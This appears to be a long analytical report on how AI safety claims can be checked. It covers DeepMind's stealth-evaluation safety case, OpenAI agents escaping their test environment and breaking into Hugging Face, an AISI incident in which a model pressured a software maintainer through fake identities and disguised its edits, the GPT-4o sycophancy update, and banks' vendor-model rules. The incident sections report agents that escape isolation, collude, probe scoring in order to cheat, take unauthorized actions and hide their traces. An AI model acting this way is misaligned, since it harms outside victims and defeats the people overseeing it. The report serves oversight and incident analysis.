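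Better technical work would help most here. DeepMind made the tests public, so outsiders can run them on any version they can access. Testers could also run them on a model known to have the abilities in question, to confirm that the tests detect those abilities. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, for the reasons given earlier about models that conceal things during testing. Test scores also can't establish facts about the company, such as whether anyone independent of the release team has checked the software, or which employees and models can edit it.

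Commercial pressure may override safety. The reviewers found no description of who could veto a deployment, or of what would stop Google from weakening its oversight to save money, a possibility DeepMind had itself listed as a defeater. More testing cannot resolve this, because even if the model gets a perfect score today, Google could decide next month to let it work unsupervised. Google says DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed test results and made release decisions. To know whether the council can resist pressure, an outsider would want to see its terms of reference and a record of the releases it had delayed or refused.

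Google's published framework has a single paragraph on governance, which says the company has clearly defined responsibilities and procedures for escalating concerns. The framework leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The late safety report is some evidence of commercial pressure. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies that cannot keep such basic promises are releasing models too quickly. But the delay is weak evidence about testing, because a company can test a model properly and still be slow to publish the results.

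As a partial remedy, the reviewers suggest stating the required oversight in the safety case and treating the case as void wherever that oversight is missing. This turns a vague assumption into a condition that someone can check. Google could still let the oversight lapse, but employees and any outsiders with access could tell when it had.

Finally, the people doing the work may lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that discourages them from raising problems. The reviewers note that DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and told readers to take its human scores "with a pinch of salt". They think a proper system for ensuring competence would have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as evidence of safety. That inference is shaky, because researchers who admit the limits of their data are showing some competence, and probably some confidence that their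 employer will not punish them for it. But there is no sign that anyone had to act on these admissions.

More tests could fix the flaws the reviewers found by improving the human scores and justifying the thresholds, but technical evidence cannot show that staff will notice the next flaw or report it. An assessor could check qualifications and training records fairly easily. Culture is much harder to assess from outside, and would require interviews, records of past incidents, and evidence of what happened to people who raised concerns.

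Barrett and colleagues say that any one of these four gaps is enough to undermine confidence in a deployment. That claim is too strong for a model that could do no serious damage even unsupervised, which is what an argument from inability is usually meant to show. DeepMind's argument does not show this, because DeepMind assumed effective oversight when it set the level of stealth a model would need to cause harm. With weaker oversight a model would need less stealth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already matched people on two of the five tests.

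### Whether Google relied on the safety case

One could defend DeepMind by arguing that its paper was research and that the reviewers judged it by a standard meant for deployment decisions. The reviewers say they did apply that standard, and admit they could not tell whether the paper was research or was meant to support a deployment decision. They also say the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the whole field.

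Google's later documents suggest that the argument began as research and gradually came to be used in practice. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes Google's approach to misalignment as exploratory and states that the company had not tied the stealth and awareness tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google again tested a "similar earlier version" of the model, which solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests.

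According to the same report, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users, but judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Although the argument had no formal role in accepting risk, Google used it to decide how much a worrying result mattered. Five months later, the reviewers documented that the evidence for that inference was weak.

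In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google gave the argument a formal role by adding a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness to its framework. If a model stays below all the levels in the framework, Google treats its risk as acceptable without further mitigation. If a model reaches the stealth and awareness level, Google promises periodic assessments of the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, but not a safety case, which the framework requires only at its higher, "critical" levels. The test results therefore help determine how much scrutiny a model gets, and outsiders may see little of them. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that Google reported gains in this area for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the level, but published few details.

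### Whether safety cases suit AI companies

The reviewers wanted DeepMind to write a better safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticizes AI developers more broadly for using the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the method. Developers tend to write one when a model is finished, to argue that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, so getting through testing without a crash is only part of the argument for its safety.

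This would mean starting before training, with a log of hazards and what the developer did about each. Where some risk remained, a named risk owner would decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The reviewers found no such log in DeepMind's published material and no targets for reducing risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also rejects the suggestion, which it attributes to work from the UK AI Security Institute, that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems. It argues that a careful organization matters more when a model is capable and poorly understood. Keeping such a log and naming a risk owner would address much of the reviewers' concern about governance and culture, though a log can be as perfunctory as the Nimrod's list of hazards if nobody with authority reads it.

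Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety engineering is the right example to follow. It mostly deals with systems such as airplanes, which have a huge number of parts that engineers can understand and test. An AI system may have a fairly simple overall design built around a component that nobody understands, and the main dangers come from adversaries, either people misusing the model or the model itself. Unlike a worn airplane part, an adversarial model might behave better when it is being inspected. Shlegeris later conceded that a safety case might not have to treat the model as an adversary if researchers could first show that it was not one.

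This is a strong objection to borrowing methods that rely on stable failure rates, and it supports the reviewers' complaint about sandbagging. It is less persuasive as an objection to written arguments in general. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. DeepMind's paper partly supports this reply, since the reviewers could find the weak assumption about oversight only because Phuong and her colleagues had written down and published their argument.

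DeepMind itself likened its model to a member of staff. If the better comparison is with a company guarding against disloyal employees, the organization matters even more, because such a company limits what each person can access, watches for warning signs, and relies on managers to act on them. To complete the argument, Google would have to show what access its models have, who reviews their work, and how quickly someone can stop them.

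## Incident response and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Stopping a model quickly is part of a broader promise AI companies make to catch and correct failures. OpenAI had to act on that promise in July 2026. During an internal hacking test, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

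### Five parts of the promise

Catching and correcting a failure takes five activities, and a company can be good at some of them and bad at others.

| Activity | What the company has to do | Evidence that it can and will |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something has gone wrong | A list of the systems its monitors cover; results from planting known failures and counting how many staff catch, and how fast |
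| Containment | Stop the activity before it does more damage | Timed, unannounced drills; records of past shutdowns, including false alarms |
| Notification | Tell the people affected, the authorities and the public | Dated notices, which the recipients can confirm |
| Investigation | Establish what happened and why | Preserved logs; investigators who choose their own questions |
| Correction | Remove the cause and keep it from coming back | A repeat of the original test; a later check that the fix is still in place |

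Technical evidence helps most with detection, because engineers can measure how often a monitor flags a planted failure. But somebody has to read the alert and take it seriously. The other four activities depend mainly on people, but also on detection, since a company can't warn a victim if it doesn't know that its models have attacked anyone.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, is a summary of what went wrong. In a longer technical report from the same day, OpenAI gave many of the times to the minute. The main events were:

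| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both against the rules |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system. They take it offline and rebuild it |
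| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI staff, who begin stopping the tests |
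| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The monitoring worked on June 27. Responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal system as a message board. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A better monitor would not have helped much, because the staff already had the important facts and misjudged them.

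When the next alert came on July 5, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI. On-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen signs of it in May. The leaders treated the problem as a security flaw, had it fixed, and allowed the tests to resume. The RAF similarly failed to act on its warning from another Nimrod aircraft.

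Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8. Almost eleven and a half days passed before the alert of July 19, and staff took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Detection therefore accounted for 98% of the delay. But in the last few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, on OpenAI's own systems.

The July 19 alert was about those systems and had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the break-in. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's role first, since it had already found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation.

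OpenAI ran these tests, which were some of its most dangerous work, with less oversight than its ordinary products got. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it used them on much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The agents also lacked the filters that OpenAI applies for customers, because the tests were meant to measure their full hacking ability.

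### Who ended the break-in and who heard about it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a fairly quick response by a much smaller company. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff closed the entry route, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. But the agents had been inside over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day.

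Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the resulting timeline, in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

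OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned that its agents were responsible, and told the public the next day. In its first statement, after describing the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the July 19 activity on OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

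Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave a different account. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had not noticed the agent until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The article did contain at least one, because Reuters had missed OpenAI's inquiry of July 17. But OpenAI confirmed the article's main point in August, as Fortune (2026) noted.

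On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests, and said it was notifying the owners. In September, Fortune (2026) described a separate attack by OpenAI agents on a wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the attack.

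### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of safety cases, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

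OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the answers to the test. METR's investigators concluded instead that the agents mainly seemed to be looking for clues about how the scoring worked, so that they could cheat without failing. A company that only hid the answers better would therefore leave the main motive in place.

METR also found that at about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, but could not find out what. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

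OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, to check that few agents were missing. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it if it had lied.

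OpenAI limited METR's investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning in May and the alert of July 19. The agreed terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, though METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text disclosed. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

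METR's findings are therefore good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about OpenAI. Haddon-Cave could ask who had read the Nimrod safety case and why nobody had stopped it, but METR had no agreement that let it ask who approved the restart on July 7.

### What OpenAI stopped and changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found another version from the same family still running. Full containment took ten days from the alert, which suggests OpenAI did not have a complete record of where its models were in use.

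OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Pausing was expensive, so it is better evidence of willingness to act than a written policy, although the whole industry was watching at the time.

Under the most important new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff would then need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on June 27. That would help only if OpenAI classed a similar alert as severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but in August it was still writing some of them.

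OpenAI wrote that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of failure. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Another finding was that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software its customers get. This is reassuring for customers, but it is weak evidence about the safety of internal testing, where OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards and has to rely on isolation, monitoring and its staff. Outsiders would learn more if an independent group repeated the original test in the rebuilt environment.

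### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

How far OpenAI was at fault depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the attack.

In its August report, OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and emphasized that the agents had exploited previously unknown software flaws. It also said the safeguards on its products would have flagged much of the dangerous activity. But it conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

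The argument about unknown flaws seems weak to me. OpenAI could not have predicted the particular flaws, but it was testing how well its models find flaws, and it knew by July 5 that the models had taken over an internal system. Another escape was easy to foresee, and an attack on an outside company less so, although in May agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI has not made clear whether anyone noticed at the time.

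What staff knew, and when, is largely a question about the organization. In a civil lawsuit, a court could compel documents and testimony that METR had no power to demand. Criminal law may be less suitable, because prosecutors would probably have trouble proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why prosecutors were not charging the company under the federal computer crime law.

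### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Later that July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

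AISI staff reviewed the runs within minutes of a security alert on July 28. Within an hour they had ended all of them and isolated the machines, while OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. But the behavior had begun on July 25, so at AISI too, detection took far longer than containment. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its account, and planned an independent review by METR.

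AISI accepted that its setup was part of the cause. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

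The setup doesn't fully explain this behavior, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

A tester and a developer each have an incentive to blame the other's work for an incident. AISI admitted faults in its own test, which makes its account more credible. It was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, so the developers were in a position to dispute its findings. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both tester and developer, so no other organization had both the same knowledge and a reason to disagree.

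### Legal duties to report incidents

The California law SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets deadlines for a first report to regulators:

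| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies then owe regulators updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

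These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, not from when the incident begins. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the July 11 break-in at Hugging Face. If both sets of rules applied, it had until July 25 to report under the European code and until August 4 under SB 53. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline while its victims wait for weeks.

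It is also unclear whether the rules covered this incident. Most of SB 53's categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, mostly as small trials. The test was of hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could still argue about whether the disguised actions meet SB 53's definition. The European code is mainly about models on the market, which included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack. Neither set of duties falls on a tester such as AISI that does not develop the model.

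Outsiders would have trouble checking compliance anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

### What drills, response times and investigators would add

A timed drill would probably have exposed OpenAI's slow shutdown before July. In August the company was still building tools to let responders halt a given kind of test across all its systems.

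Drills are less good at reproducing what went wrong on June 27, when staff had ambiguous evidence and a test under way. A company could check its on-call staff's judgment by planting an ambiguous problem in a valuable run, without warning them, and seeing whether they stop the run. The company would lose some work each time, but its willingness to accept that loss would be some evidence that it would stop a run in a real incident.

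Published response times would help if companies measured them from the same starting point. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests, measured from the alert of July 19, but almost twelve days from the agents' return to the internet and almost 54 days from their first unauthorized internet access in May. AISI's response time is either one hour or about three days, depending on the starting point. A company should therefore publish when each failure began, when the first alert came and when somebody stopped it. A company that misses most of its failures would still look better than it should, because a failure that nobody notices has no response time. Deliberately planting failures is the best way to estimate how many go unnoticed.

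Independent investigators could check whether the published times are accurate. Hugging Face can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but the account of May, June and early July comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own records. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations that would trace misbehavior back to a model's training and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. To assess the response as well, investigators would need to interview the on-call staff and the people who approved the restart.

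METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on July 29, nine days after OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in. By then, the company already had some idea of what an investigator might find. If a company agreed before an incident to let investigators choose the dates and questions and publish their findings, it could not narrow the scope after seeing the evidence without openly breaking its word.

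## Relying on another company's model: the GPT-4o update and the rules for banks

OpenAI could shut down the agents it was testing because it owned the models. Most deployers, meaning organizations that put AI systems to use, have less control. They often rely on a vendor model, which another company builds and can change. A bank that uses a vendor model to answer customers' questions is responsible for the replies, but the vendor decides what goes into the training data, when to replace the model and whether to keep selling it.

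### What a deployer can test

A deployer such as a bank can test a vendor model's output on its own work. It can send the model real customers' questions, have experienced staff score the replies, and record how often the service goes down. These tests may be better than the vendor's for that narrow use, because the vendor doesn't know the bank's products or customers.

A deployer has to take much else on trust. Vendors seldom disclose a model's training data in detail, so if the deployer tests the model with published questions, it can't rule out that the answers were in that data. It can reduce this problem by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

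Undisclosed changes are harder to deal with. The vendor can alter the model, its filters or its standing instructions without changing the product's name. A deployer can watch for this by asking the same questions every day. If a change affected one reply in a hundred, 200 independent questions would produce at least one affected reply about 87% of the time. But these models often word their replies differently between runs, so someone has to separate a real change from ordinary variation. The change may also affect only subjects that the questions don't cover.

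A deployer also sees only its own traffic, so if the same model is failing at fifty other companies, the vendor may be the only one able to notice. No test of a model can show that the vendor will still offer it next month.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

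OpenAI explained the failure twice. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2.

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, with a mix of reward signals that score the model's replies. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

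Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' opinions have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favors honesty over flattery as long as the weight w is below one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would both pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they would raise w to 0.4, and training would start to favor flattery.

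OpenAI's evaluations on stored questions, on subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

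OpenAI also has experts who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.

The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor basis for the decision because it measured users' approval of the replies, which one of the new reward signals had trained the model to win.

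OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a partial fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

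OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It said problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good, and that it would let volunteers try new versions early in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

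Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI would now hold back a version that users like if a few testers were uneasy about it, although they can check whether it announces the updates they detect. A published list of launches it had delayed because of testers' unease would be some evidence.

### Whether the update reached businesses

OpenAI discussed only ChatGPT in its two accounts. A business that builds an OpenAI model into its own product normally uses the company's API, which lets the business's software send requests to OpenAI's. API customers can use version pinning, which means choosing a dated version of a model that is supposed to stay the same. They could also request "chatgpt-4o-latest". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explained that this name pointed to whatever model ChatGPT was using at the time, and described another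 model, GPT-4.1, as the steadier option.

A business that used the "latest" model name therefore probably received the sycophantic version, and one that had pinned a dated version probably did not. OpenAI has not confirmed either point in its accounts of the update. Employees who used ordinary paid ChatGPT subscriptions at work were more clearly exposed.

### The rules for banks

Banks have relied on other companies' models for decades, for example to score loan applicants, and bank regulators have written more about the practice than most other regulators. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to validate vendor models and to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. They also said banks should expect vendors to share test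 results and monitor their products' performance.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) describes this as a shift from a comparatively prescriptive framework to one that each bank tailors to its own risks. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

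Under SR 26-2, a bank should validate a vendor model itself or hire someone to do so. It should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that the model is accurate and fit for its purpose. The regulators acknowledge that vendors might not share their code, data or methods. The section on vendors contains nothing about a right to audit the vendor or notice of changes, and the regulators have dropped their earlier request for a contingency plan.

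SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the regulators' plan to issue a request for information on how banks use them. Banks therefore have specific guidance on validating a conventional credit-scoring model they buy, but not a chatbot, which is harder to inspect and may change more often.

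That doesn't exempt the chatbot from supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk-management expectations still apply to it. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

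In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence". It suggests judging risk by the consequences of a failure rather than by how advanced the technology is, since a simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists several steps relevant to vendor models. A bank may reassess each use after a material change, adapt its validation if it relies on a model that the vendor continuously updates, and document and test its fallback arrangements for the more serious uses. These steps are optional because the OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, but banks can learn from it what an examiner might ask about.

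The European Union has gone further with a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025. It covers digital services from outside suppliers, a category broad enough to include a model that a bank uses over the internet. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. The contract must also require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service, and to keep the service running for a transition period if the bank leaves. These terms cover most of what the American guidance on vendors omits. But a supplier could argue that it doesn't have to report a change in how agreeable a chatbot is, because the change doesn't affect its ability to provide the service.

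### An update after 3,000 clean tests

A hypothetical bank uses a vendor's model to answer customers' questions about loans and savings. It pins a dated version of the model and tests it on 3,000 independent questions. No reply misstates a fee or an interest rate, so by the rule of three the bank can claim with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Six months later the vendor retires that version and moves the bank to a new one.

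The test result is still true of the old version, but that version is no longer in use. The bank still has its questions, its scoring guide and a record of the old replies, so the next round of testing will take less work. Most of what it knows about its own staff also still applies, such as how quickly they can switch the assistant off, though reviewers who have learned to spot the old model's mistakes may miss new ones.

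The bank can't carry over its claim about the error rate without some reason to think the two versions behave alike. Suppose it judges that there is a 90% chance that the update made no difference to errors of this kind, and a 10% chance that it raised the rate to 2%. Using 0.1% as the old rate, the expected rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

That is nearly three times the limit the bank had set, and about 70% of it comes from the possibility that the update made things worse.

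If the bank runs 149 new tests and finds no errors, it can rule out an error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. This takes about 12 hours if a reviewer spends five minutes on each reply. Restoring the original claim takes another 3,000 tests without an error, or 250 hours, which is more than six weeks' work for one person. OpenAI made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Restoring the claim after each one would take one reviewer more than half the year. Software can shorten the work by comparing the old and new replies and sending people only those that differ in substance.

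A more serious weakness of retesting is that the bank finds only the kinds of failure it looks for. A newly sycophantic model could state fees correctly 3,000 times and then agree with a customer who wants to put all of his emergency savings into one company's shares. OpenAI missed this kind of failure even though it knew what it had changed. The bank knows much less about the change, but it knows which mistakes would hurt its customers, so before the update it could have written tests for whether the model encourages bad financial decisions.

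The bank has five main controls, and most of them depend partly on the vendor:

| Control | What the bank gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The same model until the bank chooses to move | The vendor retires the version, or changes a filter around it |
| Notice period | Time to test a new version before customers use it | The vendor considers a change too small to announce |
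| Retesting | Fresh evidence about the new version | The tests don't cover the failure that matters |
| Fallback model | A service that continues if the main model disappears | Nobody has tested the fallback recently, or it comes from the same vendor |
| Right to audit | Access to the vendor's records of changes and failures | The auditor arrives months after the change |

Pinning also works only as long as someone keeps the version available. Databricks, a platform that offers models from several developers, scheduled its retirement of GPT-5 for December 11, 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI released the model. For some retired models, Databricks temporarily redirects requests to a replacement, but only if the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. From November 19, for example, requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Backwards compatibility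 keeps the customer's software working, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model will give the same answers.

Under Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, by contrast, requests that name a retired model fail. A failure is more disruptive than a redirect, but the bank is certain to notice it. With a redirect, the bank could serve its customers with an untested model without realizing it, unless someone had read the notice.

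### When a vendor withdraws a model

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it did so that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

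Customers had no time to prepare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that had already tested one of them as a fallback could have switched to it the same evening. A fallback from another company would have been safer, since the next order might cover everything a vendor sells.

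The government relaxed the controls on June 30, after what Fortune (2026) described as two weeks of work with Anthropic. The models returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began, with new safeguards and changes to access, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). A bank that had tested Fable 5 in early June would therefore have had to check whether its results still applied, even though the model had the same name.

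Anthropic withdrew the models under a government order, which no contract could have made it defy. The European rule about a transition period wouldn't have helped much either, because a vendor can't keep a service running if its own government forbids it. Eight weeks before the suspension, American regulators had dropped their request for contingency plans from the guidance on vendor models. The new guidance didn't cover generative models anyway, but the suspension was a good reason to restore the request.

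A bank may also depend on a model without knowing it if the model is inside another supplier's software. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, advises companies to ask their suppliers how they choose models, when the models change, and how customers will find out.

### Who pays if the model is wrong

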